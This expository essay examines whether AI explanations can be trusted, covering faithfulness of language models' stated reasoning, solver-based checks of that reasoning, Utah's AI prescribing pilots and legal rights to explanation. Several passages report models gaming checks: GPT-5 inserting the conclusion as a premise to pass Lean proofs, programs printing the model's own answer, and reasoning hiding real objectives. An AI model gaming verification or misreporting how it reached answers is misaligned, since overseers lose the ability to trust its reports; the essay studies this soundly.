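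*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Repeated runs would be better evidence.

Some people expect models' explanations to become more faithful as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. Training models to reason at length seems to help, since Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, mentioned only 7% of hints. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more informative explanations, but they saw no clear trend with size among commercial models. Barez and colleagues argue that better performance doesn't require more faithful explanations, and that sequential text may never capture computations that run in parallel.

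### When the text is part of the computation

On hard problems, a model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer. Defenders of stated reasoning argue that the text is then part of the computation, so the model can't have made it up afterwards. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, agree that models depend on this text but deny that this makes the text an explanation.

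A language model has been compared to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. She has to write down anything she will need later. But she may do several calculations in her head and write only the result, or use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones:

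$$1\cdot14+1\cdot5+2\cdot2+5\cdot1+14\cdot1=42$$

The program needs every number on the list, but the list doesn't show this formula. Another standard formula gives 42 by multiplying 14 by 3. A program could also add 10 to each number when writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back, which would make the list useless to anyone who didn't know the code.

These examples show that a necessary text can be misleading, not that language models' reasoning usually is. Levy and colleagues state as a general fact that this reasoning is not a faithful explanation, but the prediction results show that this claim is too strong. Corrupting a step can also recover some of the missing information. If someone changes 14 to 15 on the list, the longer formula gives 44 as the next number and the shorter one gives 45, so the number the model writes next shows which formula it is using.

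Evidence also suggests that written steps can help a model regardless of what they mean. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that adding meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, let models solve some problems they had previously failed. Other researchers found that models trained on random or corrupted reasoning performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. So if a model answers better when it writes out its reasoning, that doesn't show that the words mean what they seem to mean. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task, which seems right, since the same model may need its written reasoning for a hard problem but not for an easy one.

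### Doctors, applicants and human reasons

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but supports it with textbook medicine. A doctor can compare the textbook argument with the patient's symptoms and perhaps catch a wrong diagnosis. The argument then serves as a justification, which MYCIN's traces failed to provide even though they were faithful.

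Barez and colleagues reply that such text may encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. Suppose the model actually matched patients by the type of scanner their hospital used. Its textbook arguments could still look fine at that hospital, so the doctors there would have no warning that it might fail elsewhere. The benefit also depends on the reader's knowledge. Ana can check whether the lender recorded her debt correctly, but she can't judge a claim that people like her often miss payments.

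Another defense is that people misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own choices. Patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up reasons for actions started by the hemisphere that doesn't control speech. If we accept explanations from loan officers, it may seem unfair to hold a model's explanations to a higher standard.

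Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a stricter standard than people. Investigators can check what people in critical jobs say against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its text, which they think doesn't normally happen to people. Researchers are also allowed to inspect a model's activations, whereas law and morality protect people's thoughts.

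The claim about training is doubtful, since many jobs reward people for giving acceptable reasons instead of their real ones. Inspecting activations is a real advantage, but it relies on tracing methods that don't yet work well for the largest models. A simpler advantage is that a lender can rerun its model on Ana's application with a different surname or no debt, and compare the results with the model's stated reasons. The lender can't run the same test on a loan officer, who would remember the original application.

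## What a solver can check in a model's stated reasoning

If a lender's language model writes out its reasons for refusing Ana, software can check some of them. A language model translates the reasons into logical statements, a step that researchers call autoformalization, and a solver then tests whether the refusal follows. People might take a successful check to guarantee three things:

- The conclusion follows from the premises.
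- The premises are true, and the translation keeps their meaning.
- The reasoning that passed the check is what produced the answer.

The solver can verify only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer depends on how the system is built, and showing that the premises are true requires other evidence.

### Letting the solver compute the answer

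In 2023 Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a formal language and a separate program works out the answer. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) lists the possible target languages as Python, Datalog (for facts and rules) and PDDL (for planning problems).

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, divided the work in the same way. One of their examples is the rule that a bulb glows if the circuit is complete and contains the bulb:

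Complete(circuit) ∧ Has(circuit, bulb) → Glowing(bulb)

The model translates the rule, the known facts and the question into a form a solver can run. The solver derives the answer, and a third component translates it into English. If the solver can't run the translation, the model uses the error message to try again. On five sets of logic problems, this method improved results by an average of 39.2% over asking the model directly and 18.4% over chain of thought.

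Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". But even if the formulation is wrong and the solver solves the wrong problem, its steps still show how the system computed its answer. Either way, the steps don't show why the model chose those premises.

Later systems apply the idea to written policies. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy into a logic program once. For each new case, another language model filled in a form with the relevant facts, such as the weight of a passenger's bags, without seeing the policy. A solver then applied the program to those facts. The table shows the accuracy of this method with each of four models filling in the form, and the accuracy of the same models when they read the whole policy and answered directly.

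| Task | Model alone | Model and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

On baggage fees, the three larger models scored at least 94% with the solver. All four models scored exactly 31% on income tax, which suggests that their shared translation of the tax rules was the main problem. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. The solver didn't help with workplace conduct because the rules were simple and the difficult part was judging whether a situation broke them. The language model makes that judgment when it fills in the form.

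### Checking the reasoning afterwards

Other systems let a language model answer first and then check what it wrote. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates the stated reasoning into logic one step at a time. If a step contradicts what the system has already accepted, the solver reports it. If the step follows from what the system has accepted, the system accepts it too. Otherwise, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, a supporting document or common sense, and the solver tests whether the step follows once that premise is added.

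In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023:

- The reasoning says that Charlie is at most 18. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.
- It then says that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. The document gives the benefit to everyone under 21 who lives with a parent, so this follows.
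- It concludes that Charlie qualifies, which follows from the earlier steps.

Feng and colleagues wrongly say that the solver would report a contradiction if the reasoning had put Charlie's age at 15 or less. The added premise is only that he is at most 18, which is compatible with his being 15, so the solver would find the step unproved but not contradictory. People know that someone born in 2005 turned 18 in 2023, but the translation includes only the upper limit on his age.

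| Task | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the solver's check was a good sign that an answer was correct for logic puzzles, but it made little difference for biomedical questions. In tax law, failing the check was very weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Judging by the figures, about 79% of the answers whose reasoning failed were still correct.

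Amazon Web Services offers a commercial checker for chatbots that answer questions about company policies. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of a senior who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. A chatbot tells her that she doesn't have enough. Paying in cash would cost $35.75, but the park also sells credit at a discount. The solver finds that if she buys $15 of credit for $9, she can get in for $35.34, even though using credit reduces her senior discount. Anyone can check the solver's example with a calculator, yet Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

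The service has three language models translate each answer, and by default it approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the solver proves it. In tests, it approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, or about one in 18, and it approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. When three language models judged the answers without a solver, about one approval in 13 was wrong, but they approved more than twice as many correct answers. An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for the service, but this is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%.

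Amazon's defense is that a wrong approval can do harm, while an unapproved answer can be revised or sent to an employee. That makes sense for a refund policy, as long as customers don't treat "not approved" as "wrong".

### One file under two names

An invented case shows how a solver can approve two opposite decisions. Suppose the lender has a language model read each file and record the applicant's income, job and debt, and a solver then applies the lender's rule. Ana's file is less clear than before. She has debt, her earnings vary from month to month, and she works on a contract that her client renews every year. The model records her income as low:

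- Premise: Ana's income is low.
- Rule: the lender refuses everyone with a low income.
- Conclusion: refuse Ana.

Someone then submits the same file under the name Claire. This time the model records the income as high and counts the renewed contract as a steady job:

- Premises: Claire's income is high and her job is steady.
- Rule: the lender approves everyone with a high income and a steady job.
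- Conclusion: approve Claire.

Both derivations are valid. The solver could prove that the rule never uses a name. That would be true but misleading, because the bias entered when the model recorded the premises. Using three models to translate might not help either, since they would agree if they shared the same bias.

The solver's steps accurately show how the recorded facts led to each decision, but not why the model recorded a low income for Ana and a high one for Claire. Comparing the two runs does show that the name made a difference, provided that repeated runs rule out chance. Nair and colleagues ran a similar test, rewording each question in six ways, for example to make the customer sound cheerful or frustrated. Accuracy on baggage fees fell by at most three percentage points. They didn't test changes of name, and there is less room for bias in recording a bag's weight than in judging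 whether a job is steady.

### Errors in translation

Some translations fail visibly. In Amazon's comparison, Logic-LM couldn't formalize 1,149 of the 1,689 cases, and a similar system called LINC couldn't formalize 696. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes such failures from translations that run but describe the wrong problem. These are harder to notice. Suppose a model translates the lender's rule as

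approve = high income ∧ steady job

This version leaves out the applicants whom the lender approves because they have no debt. Both versions refuse Ana, so her result doesn't reveal the error. But this version would wrongly refuse someone with a high income, no steady job and no debt.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied 950 translations that a solver could run. They compared each translation $A$ with a reference translation $B$. The two are equivalent if neither can be true while the other is false, that is, if

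$$A\wedge\neg B\quad\text{and}\quad B\wedge\neg A$$

are both impossible. In 260 cases, the translation gave the same verdict as the reference but wasn't equivalent to it. Some of these may be harmless, since a translation can correctly include something that the reference leaves out. In ordinary use there is no reference to compare with, so Singh and colleagues trained a language model to spot bad translations. Given one good and one bad translation, it scores the good one higher about 96% of the time. This is useful, but it replaces proof with another model's estimate.

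In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a logical version of a text back into English, translate that English into logic again, and use a solver to compare the two logical versions. They tested this on Texas statutes. When Singh and colleagues tested translating back into English on other material, it ranked the good translation higher only about 58% of the time, not much better than chance. A mistake can also survive the round trip. If a model has wrongly recorded Ana's income as low, the same mistake will appear in the English version and the second translation.

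Models can also add premises that make a proof work. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them. They found no evidence of systematic cheating when a model translated and proved in one pass. When they told the models to translate first and then write the proof without changing the translation, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they analyzed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because any statement follows from itself.

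Comparing the two stages exposes this trick, but DeepSeek-R1 tended to make its mistakes in the first translation, when there was nothing to compare it with. In a one-pass answer, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a language model checking the translations missed the change.

Sometimes the original text has no single correct translation. An and colleagues describe an airline policy under which passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay. The policy doesn't make clear whether this includes people who took the flight anyway. The automatic translation also missed an exception. One of its rules denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted refunds to anyone denied boarding, so the rules contradict each other when someone is denied boarding on a flight that operated.

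After people spent several hours correcting this translation, the share of correct answers that the checker approved rose from 25% to 45.5% in a test with 62 questions, and wrong approvals fell from two to zero. The test was small, and people had used some of its questions while making the corrections.

Mathematics has the same problem even though computers can check its proofs. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 145 rejected translations of mathematical statements and classified 132 as real translation errors. Some of the faulty translations were trivially true, so proving them would establish nothing. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes the opposite case, an accurate translation of a false statement about an approximation bound.

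A translation error does less harm if something else can check the final result. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) presents a system that looks for conditions that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. The system translates a language model's reasoning into logic to find faulty steps, but a separate tool then checks the proposed condition against the program. A bad translation can therefore waste time but can't get a wrong condition accepted. For Ana, the equivalent check would compare her recorded income with her bank statements, and someone would still have to decide what counts as "high".

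Many ordinary questions and rules have no obvious translation into logic. *FLARE* (2024) gives the example of whether all parts of an aloe vera plant taste good, and *interwhen* (2026) mentions rules such as "respond as soon as possible". A lender could replace "steady job" with "at least 12 months with one employer", which a solver can apply easily. But this would change the policy for people like Ana, whose work may be steady without meeting that definition.

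### Valid reasoning that did not produce the answer

Even with true premises and a perfect translation, checking the reasoning afterwards can't show that it produced the answer, because sound reasoning can still be unfaithful. Using a checker to improve the reasoning can make this problem worse. When Feng and colleagues asked the model to revise reasoning that had failed, the share that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on logic puzzles and from 15.2% to 25.2% in tax law. Accuracy changed little, from 75.8% to 74.1% on the puzzles and from 80.0% to 81.4% in tax law. A revised argument is written to satisfy the checker, so it is weak evidence of how the model reached its original answer.

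Having a solver compute the answer may not prevent this, because the language model can solve the problem before it writes the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, told three models to translate scheduling problems and logic puzzles into programs and leave the solving to the programs. In 85% of 2,000 responses, the model still did at least some of the solving in its reasoning.

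Most of the programs then computed the answer again independently, so the extra work was only wasteful. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning, and 47 just printed it. A program that prints an answer adds no guarantee that the answer is correct. When the model's own answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while 32% of the 84 that computed the answer independently were correct. When the model's answer was right, a reader could not tell from the output whether the program had computed the answer or printed it.

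Warning the models not to solve the problems reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Replacing the numbers and names in each problem with placeholders, which the program filled in only when it ran, removed 97% of it without reducing accuracy. A lender can get the same protection by finalizing its program before it receives any applications. Then the program can't contain a decision the model made about Ana, though the model could still misrecord her income when it reads her file.

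## Whether trust should rest on explanations or on tested performance

A proof, a readable rule and a model's stated reasoning are all meant to show people how a decision came about. London, Durán and Jongsma argue that people can have good grounds for trusting a well-tested system without knowing how it reaches its decisions. They write mainly about medicine, where doctors have always used some treatments that nobody could explain.

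### Treatments that nobody can explain

In a 2019 article, London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. Nobody is sure yet why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors use both drugs because trials and long experience show that they help.

Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient may die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did this, but when researchers compared them with a placebo, more of the patients taking the drugs died. London thinks theories of disease are so often incomplete or wrong that a careful test of results is better evidence than a plausible mechanism. He wants developers to test an AI system for a specific task, and doctors to use it only for that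 task.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) base a similar view on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to understand the process. Most people don't know how memory works, but they are still justified in believing what they remember about breakfast. For software, Durán and Jongsma look for signs of reliability such as tests against known results, stable answers when the assumptions vary, and a record of past successes and failures.

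Durán and Jongsma also think explanations don't remove the need for trust, because people then have to trust the program that explains the black box. The voting bug in PyXAI shows that even a program that produces formal explanations can be wrong, although a simple proof checker leaves much less to take on trust. Durán and Jongsma don't claim that reliability settles what a doctor should do. A reliable diagnosis of cancer, for example, doesn't show that a frail 90-year-old should have surgery.

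Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanations offer doctors "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A chest X-ray is typically explained with a heat map, which colors the areas that most influenced the model. A colored area might contain both a patch of infected lung and the edge of the heart, and the map doesn't show which of them influenced the model. A doctor who sees the infection will probably assume that the model responded to it too, and feel reassured without good reason. They accept that heat maps can help developers find faults, but for individual patients they recommend thorough testing instead. A logic-based explanation that gave a proved list of pixels would also fail to show whether the model had responded to the infection or to the heart's edge.

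Explaining can also simply take too long. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, describe it as a search for common ground. An explainer knows $N$ concepts, the listener shares $K$ of them, and the explainer tries one after another until she finds a shared concept to build on. If she has no idea which ones they share, she should expect to need

$$\frac{N}{K+1}$$

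attempts. With 100 concepts and four in common, that is 20 attempts. Each failure also gives the two of them reason to think they have less in common than they had hoped, so they may sensibly give up even though common ground exists. For example, an engineer might start explaining a random forest to a doctor with mathematics, unaware that the doctor would have understood a comparison with getting second opinions.

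Truong and colleagues conclude that people sometimes have to trust a claim without understanding it. They call trust an inferior substitute for understanding, because someone who merely trusts a claim can't adapt it to a new situation. They also worry that people will settle for fluent but spurious explanations from language models. A good test record would at least be a better basis for trust than fluency.

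### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying out trust of this kind on real patients. On October 5, 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne without a doctor's appointment. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages, with less review at each:

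| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | the first 100 | two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Two | up to 500 | a physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | later patients | a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and has to meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Both of these targets concern results rather than explanations. The company's chief medical advisor said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

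The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes the permission as twelve months of relief from regulation, not an endorsement of the system. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the system's outputs cause, which gives the company its own reason to care about performance.

Testing a treatment on a few hundred patients can't show that a serious harm is very rare. If each patient has a probability $p$ of serious harm, the chance that $n$ patients all escape it is $(1-p)^n$. For a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of 500 patients will suffer it. Even if all 500 are unharmed, the state can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%, or one in 167. That limit may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm.

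Utah took a bigger risk earlier in 2026, when it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the program to be suspended immediately, and the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a physician still approved every renewal, and that review would loosen only after the system had proved consistently safe.

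Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months' results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Because only the disagreements went to a second physician, this review could only raise the agreement rate. Doctronic would meet the 95% standard in the acne pilot only if judged by the 97% figure.

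The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They were checking recommendations the AI had already made, and experiments suggest that seeing an AI's recommendation changes what doctors decide. A fairer test would have the reviewers decide before seeing it. Even then, agreement would show only that the AI prescribes as doctors do. To learn whether the AI's patients do as well as they would with a doctor, the state would have to compare their health with that of similar people who see one.

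### What tests miss

A system may also do well in a test and badly with other patients. Epic, which makes hospital records software, has a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such models are often scored by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found a score of 0.63.

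A model can get worse after a good test without any change in this score. The same article describes a study of four clinical AI systems in use, whose calibration declined earlier and more consistently than their ability to rank patients. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will fall ill. If every patient's true risk then doubled, the model would still rank patients in the right order, so its score would stay the same, but it would understate everyone's risk by half.

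Sometimes the test measures the wrong thing. A commercial program applied to about 200 million Americans chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, and explaining one patient's score might not have either, because the mistake was the designers' choice to predict costs.

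A high score can also hide inconsistency, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of being right each time someone asks it a question. If its mistakes are random and someone asks it each question four times, it will be right all four times on about 85% of questions. A hospital that saw only the 96% figure wouldn't expect the model to change its answer when a nurse asked again.

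None of this refutes London's argument, because more careful testing can find these faults by including outside patients, running for longer or repeating questions. Only in the example about costs did finding the fault also require knowing something about the program's design.

The harder cases are too rare or too new for any test to include, but a proof can cover them. For example, doctors avoid prescribing some acne creams during pregnancy. If a prescribing system used a decision tree, a solver could prove that it never prescribes these creams to anyone recorded as pregnant. But the proof would be useful only because doctors already know the system must never do this, and it would not protect a patient whose record was wrong.

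### Does explaining a system make people trust it?

People who favor explanations often expect them to increase trust, and on average they do, slightly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This is weak by the scale used in the paper, though Atf and Lewis call it moderate in the abstract. Explainability therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust.

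The results also varied widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. A bigger limitation is that the correlation concerns how much people trusted a system, whether or not it deserved their trust. If an explanation makes people trust a bad system more, it adds to the correlation but leaves them worse off.

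Experiments that give people both good and bad advice are more informative. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician saw nine written cases, and that 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions while 231 did not. Some of the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Without the AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

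| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

On average, the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice, even though they gave clinicians the information they needed to distrust it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations showed the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

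Explanations have added little in other medical experiments too. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. An AI's suggestion strongly influenced their choices, but adding an explanation of which features mattered did not increase that influence. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more likely to have acted on them.

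*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with an AI's predictions. Adding a heat map raised accuracy to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. The review also describes a study of 118 people without medical training, who understood and trusted a model more with counterfactual explanations than with two other kinds. That study doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

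*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favorable result. But the advice in that study was always correct, so anything that made people follow it would have made them more accurate. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend further studies with incorrect advice.

### Trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how people respond when a persuasive explanation accompanies a wrong answer. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. For each answer, people rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had mainly based it on. They said it was the explanation about 65% of the time.

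| Basis for trust | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define trust as warranted to the extent that it changes when a system gets better or worse. When people relied on the explanation, their trust was 0.06 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they relied on what they already knew, it was 1.29 points higher. People also trusted wrong answers less when the questions were easy.

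These figures probably overstate the danger of ordinary mistakes. The researchers discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy before the experiment began, whereas many of an AI's real mistakes come with weak explanations. Participants also only rated their trust and didn't have to act on it. Those who cited prior knowledge may have done so mainly on questions they could answer themselves, so the second row doesn't show that a little background knowledge protects people. Biased advice misled Jabbour's clinicians despite their years of training.

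### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. In their view, explanations so often disappoint because most of them describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is right.

Their test of success is complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. This demanding standard is justified because explanations tend to make people follow an AI's advice. If the AI is much better than they are, their accuracy rises even if they follow it blindly, and the hospital could do just as well by letting the AI decide.

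Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, on tasks that include predicting income, stock prices and reoffending. In 21 of them, people working with the AI and its explanations did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence in them, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Explanations did help in the remaining five, the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that people could use the explanation to check the answer. They made this judgment themselves and already knew the results, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Still, the pattern fits the later experiments with clinicians, in which explanations also described the model.

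One of the five tasks was solving a maze. An AI says that there is a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path could take a long time, but anyone can check the highlighted one by following it with a finger. Even a bad AI is useful under these conditions. In another of their examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is. Avery, who is right 80% of the time on her own, accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the other problems herself. Her accuracy becomes

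$$0.1+0.9\times0.8=0.82$$

so she does slightly better than she would alone, with help from an AI that is nearly always wrong.

If test results show a doctor only that an AI is right more often than she is, her best policy is to follow it every time, which makes her exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, she needs some way to tell which answers to reject, though it doesn't have to be an explanation. Fok and Weld mention photographers who usually rely on a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, because they have learned that it makes mistakes there. A hospital could similarly learn where an AI makes mistakes by testing it separately on different groups of patients.

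Fok and Weld also question how researchers judge reliance. Researchers often call it appropriate to accept an AI's advice if the advice turns out to be correct, and inappropriate if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By this definition, the loan officer was right to accept the advice in the first case and wrong in the second, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she could have expected the AI to do better than she would. Their definition is closer to warranted trust because it depends on the system's reliability rather than on luck.

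On their account, an explanation of a single decision doesn't have to be faithful. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer, whether or not the AI used that sentence to find it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know how the AI will behave in future. An unfaithful explanation won't help a developer find a fault or an auditor find a bias.

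### Routes, diagnoses and loans

The highlighted path is a witness, since it alone proves that the maze has a way through. Witnesses are just as useful for many practical problems. If a program reports that a van can visit 30 addresses in under 100 kilometers, it can show the route, and the driver can add up the distances. A hospital can check a schedule by confirming that no nurse is on two wards at once.

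If the program reports that there is no such route, proving it right takes a derivation that rules out every route, not just one. The derivation may be far too long for a person to read, but a separate program can check it. Showing that 92 kilometers is the shortest possible distance takes both a route of that length and a proof that no shorter one exists.

In these problems, the answer depends only on facts that the person checking already has, such as a map, but a diagnosis depends on the patient's actual condition. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over who is short of breath. For an 85-year-old who is short of breath, {80 or over, short of breath} is a sufficient reason for the diagnosis, and a solver can prove it. The proof verifies what the model computes, not whether she has pneumonia. A witness has the same limitation. If the model declares a 79-year-old with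 the same symptoms free of pneumonia, that case shows how the model behaves, but not whether either patient has pneumonia.

The proof could still be useful to her doctor, perhaps more so than a heat map. It would show that nothing on the X-ray could have changed the model's answer, so the doctor would learn nothing new from that answer. She would have good reason to ignore it, although she would have to make the diagnosis herself. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can expose serious errors in this way, but they expect it to be rare, because a wrong answer often comes with a believable reason. A proved reason may be believable too, so it would be worth repeating Jabbour's experiment with proved reasons in place of the original explanations.

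Some medical explanations let a doctor check the answer by pointing to evidence about the patient. If an AI reports a broken wrist and marks the fracture on the X-ray, a doctor who can read X-rays can check whether the bone is broken there. This works better for confirming a fracture than for ruling one out, since the absence of a mark doesn't show that the wrist is sound.

Ana can verify that her loan refusal follows from the lender's rule, and she can compare the income on record with her payslips. But neither she nor the lender can verify that she would have failed to repay. No explanation would change that, so the lender has to rely on how well its model predicts repayment.

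A lending model is harder to test than an acne treatment because the lender learns whether the people it approves repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have. Its records could therefore make the model look accurate even if most of the refusals were mistakes. To find out, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants the model rejects, much as a drug trial assigns treatments at random, and accept the losses if they default.

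## What the law asks of an explanation

Suppose the lender runs this experiment and finds that four in five of the people its model rejects would have defaulted. Of every 10,000 people it rejects, about 2,000 would have repaid, and the experiment can't show whether Ana is one of them. Many legal scholars hold that the lender owes her reasons however well its model performs, so that she can argue that the lender got her case wrong or that it shouldn't judge people this way at all.

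*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) distinguishes two arguments for this view. The practical argument is that people need information to act. The moral argument is that a person deserves to know what counted against her, even if she can do nothing about it. Neither argument settles what an explanation must contain, and European and American law differ on this.

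### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, identified only as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

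The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. The company provided nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, so CK took the city to court.

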